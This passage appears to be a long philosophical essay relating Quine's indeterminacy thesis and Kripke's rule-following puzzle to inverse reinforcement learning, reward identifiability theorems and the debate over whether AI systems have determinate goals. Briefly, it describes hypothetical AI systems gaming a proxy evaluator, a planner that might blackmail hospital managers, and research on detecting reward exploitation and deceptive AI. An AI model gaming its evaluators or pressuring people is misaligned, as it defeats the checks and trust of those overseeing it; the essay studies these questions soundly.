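Quine's answer to Chomsky assumes that there is a fact about which of two rival physical theories is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quine changed his mind several times about what to say if two complete theories of the world fitted all possible observations equally well. Sometimes he took what he called the "sectarian" view, that only our own theory would be true, and sometimes the "ecumenical" view, that both would be.

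The philosopher Roger Gibson argued that this left Quine with a dilemma. If only one theory is true, the other is false even though it gets every possible observation right. That is awkward for Quine, an empiricist who thinks that all our evidence about the world comes through the senses. If both are true, they are two descriptions of the same world, and choosing between them looks much like choosing between translation manuals, so Quine would lose his contrast between physics and translation. *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory* (2003), a dissertation that defends the contrast, treats Gibson as one of the two commentators most important to answer.

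Gibson's dilemma concerns theories that no possible observation could tell apart, so it weakens the distinction between a lack of evidence and a lack of fact less in everyday cases. Whichever response Quine chooses, there is a fact about whether a locked safe contains gold, because someone could open the safe. The same is true of what a trained agent will do in a new level.

Other critics doubt that translation is any worse off than physics. Peterson (1984), in *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination*, discusses those who find Quine's thesis "true, but innocent". They agree that rival translations fit the evidence but see this as ordinary scientific underdetermination that happens to occur in linguistics. Quine's defenders reply that facts make scientific claims true or false, whether or not we can know those facts, but no facts do this for claims about meaning. The critics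 answer that there are such facts and that linguists study them. The defenders then object that linguistics relies so heavily on "meanings" that it is as suspect as translation, and by this point each side is assuming what the other denies.

Peterson thinks the critics should have compared semantic indeterminacy with indeterminacy in quantum mechanics. On one common interpretation of that theory, a particle can lack an exact position until someone measures it, so some questions about its position have no answer. If physics is respectable despite such gaps, then a missing fact about meaning is not enough to discredit the study of meaning. This reply would make Quine's thesis less alarming without refuting it.

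Much of the dispute is about which physical facts could bear on meaning. Two translations might both fit everything a speaker would ever say, while only one fits the facts about the speaker's brain or the causal links between words and things. Moore mentions both kinds of fact as ones that might decide between the translations. In his terms, the rabbit story shows at most that the two translations are empirically equivalent with respect to speech, but Quine needs them to be physically equivalent. *The Asymmetry* concludes that Quine's definitive arguments for indeterminacy come from his behaviorism rather than his physicalism. If that is right, people who reject behaviorism can accept the rabbit story and still expect facts about the speaker's brain to determine which translation is correct.

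Quine anticipated this response. He warned against thinking of the speaker as a black box with the answer hidden inside. He was willing to expect a distinct physical mechanism behind every really distinct mental state, but he saw no reason to expect one behind every distinction that people can put into words. He thought the difference between believing A and believing B might exist only in words.

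### Reference and paternity

George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, explains why Quine moved so quickly from "several translations fit" to "there is no fact". He compares claims about reference with claims about paternity. Suppose either of two men could be a child's father, and all the evidence that could settle the question is gone. One of them still is the father, because fatherhood is a natural relation that exists whether or not anyone can detect it. If reference were a hidden relation like this between words and things, then finding that several translations fit a speaker's behavior would show only that we don't know which is right.

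According to George, Quine thought that when we say another person's word refers to rabbits, we are only pairing it with our word "rabbit" as part of a translation scheme that fits the person's observable behavior. Suppose that an equally good scheme paired our neighbor Smith's word "rabbit" with our word "cabbage" and compensated by translating his other words differently. Quine would say that someone who knew all this and still wondered whether Smith really meant cabbages was not asking a genuine question.

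George uses this to explain why Quine could say, without contradicting himself, that his own word "rabbit" refers to rabbits. The claim is trivial in his own language, because he is using the word "rabbit" to say what "rabbit" refers to. What a word refers to is a substantial question only when someone translates one language into another.

But George also observes that Quine assumed this view of reference more than he defended it. His opponents can therefore reject it. A philosopher who thinks reference consists in some causal connection between words and things will see rival translations as rival hypotheses about that connection, and so as merely underdetermined.

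George finds another problem in the evidence that the translations are supposed to fit, which is mainly speakers' assent to sentences and dissent from them. Quine needs assent to be publicly observable, so it cannot be an inner feeling of agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in certain muscle fibers, but George points out that these are rarely visible except during surgery.

The disagreement carries over to goals. A goal reductionist thinks that two equally good summaries of an agent's behavior leave nothing further to find out, as Quine thinks of two equally good translations. A goal realist, who believes there is an inner goal behind the behavior, can treat "which goal does it have?" as more like "who is the father?", a question that has an answer even if the available evidence doesn't settle it. Producing two goals that fit everything the agent does can't resolve the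 dispute, because the two sides disagree about what that would show.

### Plus and quus

Quine's rival translation manuals were supposed to differ dramatically. Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, notes that the finer details of meaning could be indeterminate even if all good translations agreed on the broad meaning of every sentence. Bostrom thinks there is probably not much large-scale indeterminacy. His examples of the small-scale kind include a case of Kripke's that doesn't require a foreign language.

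The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rule-following describes the case. Someone who has never dealt with a number as large as 57 has to work out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, called "quus":

$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x+y & \text{if } x,y<57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Everything the person has ever calculated fits both functions. If they meant quus, then the answer that agrees with what they meant is 5.

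This resembles having too little training data, and it would be the same problem if the sceptic were trying to predict the person's next answer. We could then settle it by asking for the sum and hearing "125". But the sceptic can accept that the person will say "125". She allows them a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behavior, and asks which of these facts makes it the case that they meant addition. The answer "125" doesn't settle that, because someone who meant quus might also say "125" by mistake.

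One reply is that the person was always disposed to give the sum, even for numbers they had not yet encountered. The sceptic can then redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers too large for the person to have any disposition to add. The person would then give the same answers under both hypotheses. Kripke also objected that dispositions concern what a person *will* say, whereas meaning is supposed to determine what they *should* say.

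Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable", and there are many proposals for avoiding it. We don't need any of them to see that the sceptic is attacking content rather than predictions about behavior. Her argument gives nobody a reason to expect a working calculator to display 5 when asked for 68 + 57. Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue" (a color word that covers green things before a certain time and blue things after it), by contrast, is about what past observations entitle us to predict.

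### The coin and its parts

Quine distinguished several degrees of underdetermination. A theory may go beyond the evidence collected so far, beyond all the evidence anyone will ever collect, or beyond every possible observation. The choice between "coin" and "right end" in CoinRun is underdetermined only in the first and weakest sense. The two goals lead to different behavior when the coin is moved, so they are not empirically equivalent, and by Moore's definition the choice between them can't be indeterminate.

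Someone could use the sceptic's point about mistakes to defend "coin" as the agent's goal. Perhaps the agent wanted the coin all along but wrongly took it to be at the end of the level. This explanation adds a claim about what the agent registers, which researchers can investigate. Evidence that the agent's internal state may not represent the coin at all already counts against that claim.

The agent on the plain strip is a harder case, because its two possible goals produce the same behavior in every level. But if having one goal rather than the other is just a matter of which edge the network tracks, then the two accounts describe different physical states of the network, and behavior merely underdetermines which account is correct.

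To find a better candidate for indeterminacy, we can adapt Quine's rabbit. Let $R_{\text{coin}}$ give 10 points when the character touches a coin, and let $R_{\text{part}}$ give 10 points when the character touches an undetached part of a coin. The character can't do one without doing the other, so

$$R_{\text{coin}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{part}}(s,a,s') \quad \text{for all } s, a, s'.$$

No level can distinguish these goals, because every policy earns the same score under both. Training with $R_{\text{coin}}$ would also be the same process as training with $R_{\text{part}}$. With the same random seed, it would produce the same network, so there would be only one agent, with two descriptions of what it wants.

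This works only if the wording is precise. An agent seeking coin parts of any kind would go for half of a broken coin, and an agent seeking as many undetached parts as possible might prefer big coins to small ones. Designers could build levels to test for either goal.

Even with the right wording, it isn't clear that the example involves two goals. The same situations satisfy "reach a coin" and "reach an undetached coin part", as in Quine's warning about "gavagai". If a goal is just a reward function, there is only one goal and nothing is indeterminate. There are two only if a goal's content is finer-grained than a reward function and distinguishes whole coins from their attached parts.

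Human thoughts may have content this fine-grained, but it is hard to see what would give the CoinRun agent such content. Quine held that our notion of what a term refers to depends on grammatical devices such as pronouns, plurals and "the same", and that we can apply that notion to another language only after deciding what corresponds to these devices. The CoinRun network turns pictures into button presses, and nothing in its output corresponds to "the same coin". Causal connections don't obviously help either, since the pixels that make up the coin on the screen also make up the coin's parts.

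Kripke's method produces pairs of goals that differ in what would satisfy them, such as "reach the coin in every level" and "reach the coin in every level whose pictures the network can receive, and reach the nearest lava in all others". The network accepts only pictures of a fixed size and format, and its policy gives actions only for those pictures, so the two goals conflict only in levels that this agent could never play. A Kripkean sceptic would say that no fact about the agent makes one of them its real goal. Someone who thinks the simpler goal is obviously the right one would have to explain why simplicity determines what the goal *is* rather than which description is more convenient. Whoever is right, the agent will make the same moves in every level it can be given.

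## Goals that even complete knowledge of behavior does not settle

Quine's translators had to work out what a speaker meant from what the speaker did. Machine-learning researchers face a similar task in *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function. In the inverse problem, researchers start with a policy, or recordings of an agent following one, and look for a reward function that would explain it. A psychologist might use such methods to learn what a mouse values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that engineers have used them to guide self-driving cars. It also calls the problem "ill-posed" because many reward functions can yield the same behavior.

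Researchers have proved theorems about exactly how much an agent's behavior leaves undetermined about its goals. These theorems are the closest thing to semantic indeterminacy in the mathematics of AI goals.

### Doubts that another environment can remove

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask what an experimenter could learn by watching the same agent in several environments. In their example, an agent in a grid maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. That square may be the only one that gives it any reward, or another square, $y$, may give a smaller reward, which the agent collects only when $y$ lies on a shortest path to $x$. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, then $y$ must be rewarding, and the distances indicate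 roughly how rewarding it is.

Amin and Singh use the term *experimental unidentifiability* for cases where the behavior observed so far is optimal under several reward functions that would lead to different behavior in other environments. *Representational unidentifiability* remains after every possible experiment. Suppose four squares give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 gives 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent would behave the same way with either set of rewards in every environment. Amin and Singh think that such functions are not really different, just as a price is the same whether it is given in dollars or cents.

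They prove that an experimenter who could build any environment would need only a few. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of squares by staying in one or moving to the other, which eliminates half the candidates for the best square each time. The same method finds the worst square. The experimenter then lets the agent either stay in another square or take a gamble between the best and the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent switches shows where that square's reward lies between the two extremes. The number of environments needed grows only with $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of squares and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error.

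Real experimenters have less power, and they can learn very little from a single environment. Amin and Singh simulated agents in 10×10 mazes where one square gave 10 points, five gave 1 point and the rest gave nothing. The best method that used only one maze misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5 points.

No amount of evidence from these experiments can exclude one rival explanation, which is that the agent values nothing and simply happens to walk to $x$ each time. Such an agent gets the same reward everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it, including the one the experimenter observed. Amin and Singh therefore count a method as successful if it is right about every agent whose rewards vary, whatever it concludes about the others.

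### One corridor, several reward functions

A small example lets the reader check these claims by hand. An agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It moves one cell left or right at each step, and the game ends when it reaches either end. A coin lies in cell 5. The reward function $R$ gives 10 points for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, $\gamma = 0.9$. Going straight to the coin takes two steps, so the 10 points are delayed by one step and are worth 9. Going straight to the left end earns 0.

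Doubling every reward doubles these totals and changes nothing about which route is best. A less obvious change has the same effect. Designers often add small bonuses to a reward function to guide an agent while it learns, and badly chosen bonuses can teach it to do the wrong thing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a way of adding them that never changes which policies are best. They give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its "potential", and define

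$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. The potential can be any function of the state, as long as it is 0 in states that end the game.

In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be 20 in cell 2, 10 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. The shaped function $R'$ then pays the agent 8 points for stepping left from cell 3 ($0.9 \times 20 - 10$) and charges it 10 points for stepping right. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would think that the agent was supposed to go left. But the next step left, into cell 1, costs 20 points, and the totals for whole routes look like this:

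| Route from cell 3 | $R$ | $2R$ | $R'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, right | 9 | 18 | −1 |
| right, left, right, right | 7.29 | 14.58 | −2.71 |
| left, left | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Every route scores 10 points less under $R'$ than under $R$. The potential the agent gains on entering a cell cancels the potential it loses on leaving, so only the potential of the starting cell remains. Since all routes start from the same cell, their ranking stays the same.

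No other environment would reveal whether the agent's reward function was $R$, $2R$ or $R'$. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two reward functions rank all policies alike under all possible *dynamics* (the rules that determine where each action leads in an environment) exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive rescaling. The 1999 paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* had already shown that any other change may make a different policy best, unless one assumes more about the environment.

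Amin and Singh's list contains rescaling and adding a constant. It omits shaping because they consider only rewards that depend on the state where the agent arrives, and most shaped functions also depend on the state it came from. Adding a constant leaves the best behavior unchanged only because their agents act forever. In the corridor, an extra 2 points per step would make the direct route worth 12.8 and pacing back and forth forever worth 20.

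### Which ambiguities stay harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether it matters that several reward functions fit the data. It doesn't matter, for a given purpose, if all of those functions give the same result for that purpose. Write $f(R)$ for the data that an agent with reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever someone wants to calculate from the inferred function, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless when

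$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

A deflationist could adopt this test unchanged. Under it, harmlessness depends on the use, so the same pair of reward functions can pass the test for one use and fail it for another.

Some agents' behavior reveals more about their rewards than others'. An agent that always chooses the best action reveals only which action is best, while one that sometimes errs, but less often when mistakes lose more reward, also reveals how much worse the other actions are. Skalse and colleagues prove that the full policy of a suitably noisy agent still leaves two ambiguities about its reward. One is shaping. The other, which they call "$S'$-redistribution", arises because an agent's choices depend on the *average* reward it expects from an action. Shifting reward from one possible result of the action to another doesn't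 change those choices if the average stays the same. Rewards for results that never happen can have any value.

Suppose that a reward function matches $R$ except that it subtracts 1,000 points when the agent presses "right" in cell 4 and slides back into cell 3. On a dry floor this never happens, so the agent's behavior there can't distinguish the two functions. If the floor is wet and one press in ten sends the agent sliding back, the expected immediate reward for pressing "right" in cell 4 becomes $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -91$. The agent then avoids the coin, whereas an agent with $R$ would still go for it.

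Shaping and rescaling therefore stay harmless when the dynamics change, while $S'$-redistribution does not. Skalse and colleagues show that if an action's results differ between the old and new environments, the inferred function could assign that action any expected reward in the new one. Skalse and Abate add that this can happen after an arbitrarily small change in the dynamics, and that every true reward function has an indistinguishable partner that fails in this way. The problem disappears if rewards can't depend on where an action leads, but that assumption helps only if it is true of the agent.

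Shaping is guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior only for the discount factor in its formula. Suppose an engineer infers the shaped function $R'$ from our agent and gives it to a less patient one, with $\gamma = 0.5$. Going straight to the coin is worth $-10 + 0.5 \times 10 = -5$. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever is worth about 3.3, so the new agent never reaches the coin. With $R$ it would have gone straight there.

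Other results look more optimistic. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that give up some reward to keep their choices varied. They prove that one can recover such an agent's reward function, up to a constant, by observing it under two discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing several agents with the same rewards but different dynamics provides enough information to train good policies in any other environment with those rewards.

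This is compatible with the theorem that no dynamics can expose shaping, because rewards in Cao and colleagues' work depend only on the state and the action. A shaped reward of this form has to use the average potential of the states an action might lead to. That average changes with the dynamics, so a second environment can expose the shaping. How much of the ambiguity is just notation therefore depends partly on which functions researchers accept as candidate reward functions.

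### Coin or right-hand cell

In the corridor, let $R_{\text{right}}$ give 10 points for reaching cell 5, whether or not the coin is there. While the coin is in cell 5, $R$ and $R_{\text{right}}$ assign the same reward to every move. If the coin is in cell 1 instead, an agent that maximizes $R$ goes left and an agent that maximizes $R_{\text{right}}$ goes right. This is the same goal-environment ambiguity as in CoinRun, and one new level removes it.

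The agent on the plain strip falls between the two categories. It might be seeking the right-hand end or fleeing the left-hand one, and no plain strip can show which. But if an experimenter could bend the strip into a horseshoe, the two ends would be close together, and an agent that wanted to be far from the left-hand end would stop around the middle of the curve instead of going to the right-hand end. Whether a doubt is experimental therefore depends on which environments someone can build.

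### A maximizer, a minimizer and a fixed rule

Everything so far assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or at least that its mistakes follow a known pattern. But people forget things, misjudge risks and hold false beliefs in ways that don't follow a known pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who has to infer an agent's reward function and its degree of rationality at the same time.

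They describe an agent as a pair $(p, R)$. The *planner* $p$ is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the agent's biases and errors. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their first theorem is that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to $\pi$. The one-line proof uses the planner $p$ that ignores its reward function and always outputs $\pi$. An agent's behavior therefore cannot rule out any reward function, because a strange enough planner could always have produced the same behavior from that reward function.

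Suppose that our corridor agent walks toward the coin wherever it is. At least three pairs fit:

- a maximizer of $R$, which goes to the coin because that earns the most;
- a minimizer of $-R$, which goes to the coin because reaching it scores −9, the lowest total available;
- a fixed rule with zero reward, which presses "right" if the coin is to the right and "left" if it is to the left, and for which no outcome is better than any other.

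No environment would distinguish the maximizer from the minimizer, because the two minus signs cancel everywhere. The fixed rule can also match the maximizer in every environment if it is long enough. A rule of "always press right" would fail as soon as the coin moved to cell 1, and if someone swapped the two buttons and the maximizer knew about it, the rule would need a line for that too. A complete list of what the agent does in every environment can't mispredict its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that this ambiguity, unlike Amin and Singh's experimental kind, can remain however many environments the observer tries.

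The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, and the second half of their paper argues that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Start with the simplest pair that fits, $(p, R)$. A short extra piece of code can apply $p$ to $R$ and obtain the policy $\pi$. Another short piece can wrap $\pi$ in a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores rewards. So

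$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the extra code. The fixed rule with zero reward is therefore always among the simplest explanations, give or take that small constant. Reversing both signs also takes very little code, so the minimizer of $-R$ is about as simple as the maximizer of $R$.

A complete list of instructions can be as simple as a goal because a program can generate the list instead of storing it. The shortest way to generate it may be to work out what a maximizer of $R$ would do. The "fixed rule" then contains the goal-directed explanation as a subroutine. Someone who believes in inner goals could fairly object that this is the original explanation under another name. But that objection concerns what happens inside the agent, and the theorem uses only the agent's policy as evidence.

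The maximizer may still be shorter than the minimizer by a minus sign or two, but only in some programming languages. In a language where "find the smallest" is a basic command and "find the largest" is not, the minimizer would be shorter. A difference in length that depends on the choice of language is not evidence about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result also depends on the language to some extent, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the code "0" and every rival takes millions of symbols. They assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

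They also conjecture that for human beings the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. One argument for this is that human biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner that captured people's biases would have to include many details like these. People also disagree about what counts as rational, between cultures and even with themselves on different days, so the observed policy alone can't determine what is rational. The argument is plausible for people but much weaker for the corridor agent, whose sensible explanation is very short.

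### Keeping the goal and changing the planner

None of this matters for predicting the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and so can predict every action. All the pairs that fit the policy give the same predictions, so they pass Skalse and colleagues' test for this purpose.

They fail it if someone uses the inferred reward function for another purpose. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the corridor agent's goal but give the agent a better planner, one that reliably finds the highest total reward. With $R$, the new agent goes to the coin. With $-R$, it avoids the coin, because a total of 0 is better than −9. With zero reward, it has no reason to prefer any action.

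Armstrong and Mindermann describe another pair that shows how an apparent improvement can go wrong. Its reward function gives 1 point for each action that the original agent would have taken, and its planner looks only one step ahead. In the corridor, this agent walks straight to the coin and collects 1.9 points on the way. With a more capable planner that looked further ahead, the agent would avoid the coin, because reaching it ends the game. It would step right for a point, left for nothing, then right for another point, and so on forever, which is worth about 5.3 points.

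Copying a goal into a different system raises the same difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine such a case, in which an AI system watches a person, infers what the person wants and tries to provide it. If the system can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits its observations. Watching the person doesn't reduce this risk, because someone who keeps losing at chess might be a poor player who wants to win or a skilled one who wants to lose.

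Researchers are now extracting reward functions from language models. *IR$^3$* (2026) compares a model before and after training on human feedback, and infers a reward function that would account for the change in its answers. The result is a separate network, which researchers can examine for signs that the model has learned to exploit flaws in its training rewards. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same policy. It also assumes a particular planner, under which the more reward an answer earns, the more likely training makes it. That assumption rules out a minimizer before any data is considered. This is sensible for a model trained to raise its score, but the model's answers could not have established it.

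Armstrong and Mindermann think all such inferences need "normative assumptions" of this kind about what rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being foolish.

### Is there a fact about what the change would do?

If someone improves the planner, the agent may then go to the coin or avoid it, and either would be a physical event. Was anything indeterminate beforehand, or did the engineer just not know enough about the agent?

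Three programs could play the corridor game in exactly the same way. The first contains a table that lists 10 for the coin and a routine that searches for the highest total. The second lists −10 for the coin and searches for the lowest total. The third has no table, only a list of button presses. If an engineer replaces the search routine with a faster one that looks for the highest total, the first program will still go to the coin, but the second will avoid it. The third has no search routine to replace.

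These programs have the same policy but different code. Observers can't tell from behavior alone which program is running, but anyone who reads the code can predict the result of each change. In Moore's terms, the three accounts are empirically equivalent as far as behavior goes but not physically equivalent, so the case that looked most like indeterminacy is a case of underdetermination.

Trained networks are harder to divide into a goal and a planner, because nobody has labeled the parts. The CoinRun agent is a partial example, since its critic gave a high value to the end wall while its actor ran through it. If an engineer took the critic's estimates as the goal and attached a planner that sought high estimates, the resulting agent would presumably stop at the wall. If the engineer instead kept the actor and trained it further with the coins moved, the agent might go for the coin. "The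 same goal with a better planner" doesn't specify which of these changes to make. But once an engineer has specified a change, there is a fact about what the resulting agent will do, or how likely it is to do each thing, and researchers can test this.

The vagueness therefore lies in the instruction to "keep the goal". This matters in practice because an engineer who believes the system already contains a goal that can be moved to a better planner may not check what the particular operation does.

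### How close this comes to Quine

Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs have the same structure as Quine's rival translations, because in both cases the evidence constrains only the combination. A translator can change the meaning of "gavagai" and still fit the evidence by also changing the meaning of "is the same as". Likewise, an observer can reverse an agent's reward function and still predict the same behavior by also reversing its planner.

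The analogy fails because the two claims concern different evidence. Quine claimed that *all* the physical facts leave translation undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an observer who has only the agent's policy. It leaves open whether facts about a brain, a network's weights or a program's code would single out one pair, and such facts plainly help with the three corridor programs. The theorem would support Quine's stronger claim only if we agreed that nothing except behavior could bear on what an agent wants. Engineers have no reason to agree to that, since they can inspect the system's internals.

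Armstrong and Mindermann don't quite take a position on whether one pair is correct. They write of the "true decomposition" of a person's behavior, as if there were a correct pair that is hard to discover. But they define a reasonable pair as one that matches human judgments about rationality, and they stress that those judgments vary widely. They also compare their result to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot establish how they ought to be without further assumptions. If only human judgments make a pair correct, and those judgments conflict, then two AI systems could copy different goals from the same person and there might be no fact about which had copied correctly. Both systems would still act in definite ways, and the person might strongly prefer one of them.

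Some indeterminacy may remain even for an agent whose code we can read. We described the program with −10 in its table as a minimizer of $-R$. Someone else might say that the table lists *costs*, that a cost of −10 is a benefit of 10, and that the program is an ordinary maximizer of $R$ with the signs reversed in its table. Both descriptions fit every line of the code, and perhaps no fact makes one of them right. They disagree about whether an engineer who installs a routine that looks for the highest number has made the planner rational or broken it, but both predict that the program will then start avoiding the coin.

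## The argument that good behavior in deployment is all alignment needs

One person may call the numbers in a program's table costs and another may call them rewards, and they can still agree about every move the program will make. Deflationists think that questions about an AI system's goal content are either idle in this way or really about behavior. Belrose and Pope give the fullest statement of this view in the part of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* headed "Against goal realism". They do not number the steps of their argument, but it needs four premises:

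1. Talk about an AI system's goals only summarizes patterns in its behavior.
2. If two goals would never lead to different behavior, the difference between them has no practical consequences.
3. A system is aligned, in every sense that matters in practice, if it behaves rightly in the situations it is likely to meet.
4. Developers can train a system to behave rightly in those situations, and check that it does, without settling what its goal is.

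If all four are true, developers can ignore the possibility that goal content is indeterminate. The essay's attack on goal realism is the part that bears on indeterminacy. Belrose later explained that this attack was a fallback for readers who did not accept the essay's main objection to arguments that count possible goals.

### Are goals only summaries?

Belrose and Pope argue against the view that one part of an AI system, the "goal slot", holds a goal, and a separate part works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. Changing the slot's contents would redirect the whole system. The corridor program that searches a table for the highest total has this design. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce it in a large network, because it is inefficient. A planner that could serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one, while a network trained as a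 whole for one task can do without that information.

Belrose and Pope also argue that a system with an explicit inner objective may not pursue that objective in any broad sense. In their example, a hospital's planning system gets several treatment plans from a language model, uses a second network to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If the number of candidate plans became enormous, they would expect the system to pick plans that fool the second network, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They would not expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into canceling all surgery, although one might say its goal is to avoid lawsuits and blackmail might also achieve that.

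The example shows that "avoid lawsuits" is a poor description of the system. It gives weaker support to the claim that goals are summaries of behavior, because Belrose and Pope reach their prediction by thinking about the system's parts. Someone who had only summarized the system's past plans would have had no reason to expect the endless cleaning.

Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* objected to this part of the essay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose report on deceptive AI the essay criticizes, gave the example of buying a flight to New York because he wants to go there. He has in mind both that goal and how the flight will achieve it. An explicitly represented goal seems to explain what someone does, and Carlsmith worried that reductionism would miss this.

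Matthew Barnett, who shared many of the doubts about deceptive AI raised in the essay, asked why the distinction mattered. He expected people to build AI systems that have goals in the ordinary sense, including some their designers did not intend. A reductionist can say that such a system "wants" things, just as they say human beings do. Belrose replied that the essay was not meant to deny that "goals" will describe some AI systems well. In another comment, Belrose called goals "somewhat useful fictions" that help predict a system's behavior in some domains but mislead people who apply them elsewhere.

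That is a fair account of what happened in CoinRun. "Get the coin" predicted the agent's moves well on the training levels and badly on the others. So a reductionist has the same practical problem as a realist. A realist can also agree with the deflationist that the agent's inner goal matters only because of where it makes the agent run. The first premise is still in dispute, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

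### The frog and the fly

Belrose and Pope think that goal realism has already led one philosopher astray. Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is aiming at when it snaps at a fly. If the small black dots around a pond are nearly always flies, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots will snap at the same moments and eat the same number of flies, so natural selection favors them equally. Fodor insisted that there must be a fact about which of the two a frog aims at, and since selection could not have favored one over the other, he attacked the theory of natural selection.

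Belrose and Pope argue that people who worry that training cannot pick out the right goal are repeating Fodor's mistake. They draw on the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's 2013 reply to Fodor. On their account of that reply, Fodor wrongly assumes that a frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content, which selection must pin down. On this view, representations are fuzzy because they are abstractions that people draw from regularities in behavior, so selection had no choice to make between flies and dots. It only had to produce frogs that got enough to eat. Belrose and Pope conclude that training likewise only has to produce systems that "behave the right way in all scenarios they are likely to encounter".

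David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that this conflates two questions. The first is whether the frog has an inner representation at all, such as a pattern of firing neurons that makes it snap. The second is whether that pattern represents flies or black dots. Mathers could believe that the pattern is real without believing that its content is completely determinate. If he is right, Rosenberg's reply doesn't count against the existence of the inner mechanism. Someone who fears that an AI system contains a mechanism that will drive it to do harm can accept that the mechanism has no precise content and still be just as afraid of it.

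Mathers was also unimpressed by Rosenberg's wider view that mental states are never really about anything. He wrote that, taken literally, this view means nobody has ever thought about going to the shops for milk.

Rosenberg's reply has another weakness as reassurance. Flies and black dots usually go together, but an experimenter can separate them by flicking a black pellet past the frog. If the frog snaps at it, Fodor could still ask whether the frog aimed at a dot and got one, or aimed at a fly and made a mistake. Rosenberg could still answer that there is no fact about this. Either way, the frog has swallowed a pellet. A frog that moved to a pond full of drifting soot might starve even if there were no fact about what it was aiming at.

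Belrose and Pope themselves describe the rival contents as proxy goals that would "misgeneralize" in other circumstances. If so, the contents lead to different behavior in some of those circumstances, and there is a fact about how the frog would behave there. Rosenberg's reply deals with what is left of Fodor's puzzle once we know how the frog would behave in every circumstance. Alignment researchers are mostly worried about not knowing this about AI systems.

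### A dilemma for the indeterminist

In a footnote, Belrose and Pope claim that goals "supervene on" behavior, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behavior would change in some possible scenario. They add that even if a goal could change without any such change in behavior, this would have "zero practical consequences".

The remark suggests a dilemma for anyone who thinks that indeterminate goal content is a problem for alignment. Take two candidate contents for a system's goal. Let $\pi_1(x)$ be what the system would do on input $x$ if its goal had one content, and $\pi_2(x)$ what it would do if its goal had the other. Let $X$ contain every input the system could possibly receive. Then

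$$\text{either } \pi_1(x)\neq\pi_2(x) \text{ for some } x\in X, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi_1(x)=\pi_2(x) \text{ for all } x\in X.$$

If the two contents lead to different behavior on some input, as "coin" and "right-hand end" do, there is a fact about what the system would do on that input, or how likely it is to do each thing. Developers may not know this fact, but that is ordinary underdetermination. If the two contents never lead to different behavior, as with the coin and the undetached coin part, no accident or experimental result depends on which one is right.

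If attributing a content to a system leads to a wrong prediction, we can always keep the attribution by adding that the system made a mistake. For example, we can say that the frog wanted a fly and mistook the pellet for one. But if this account now predicts the same snaps as its rival in every case, the choice between them no longer makes a difference.

The dilemma requires a broad reading of $X$. The scenarios must include changes to the system as well as to its surroundings, because two pairs of planner and reward function can produce the same moves in every environment and behave differently only when an engineer replaces the planner.

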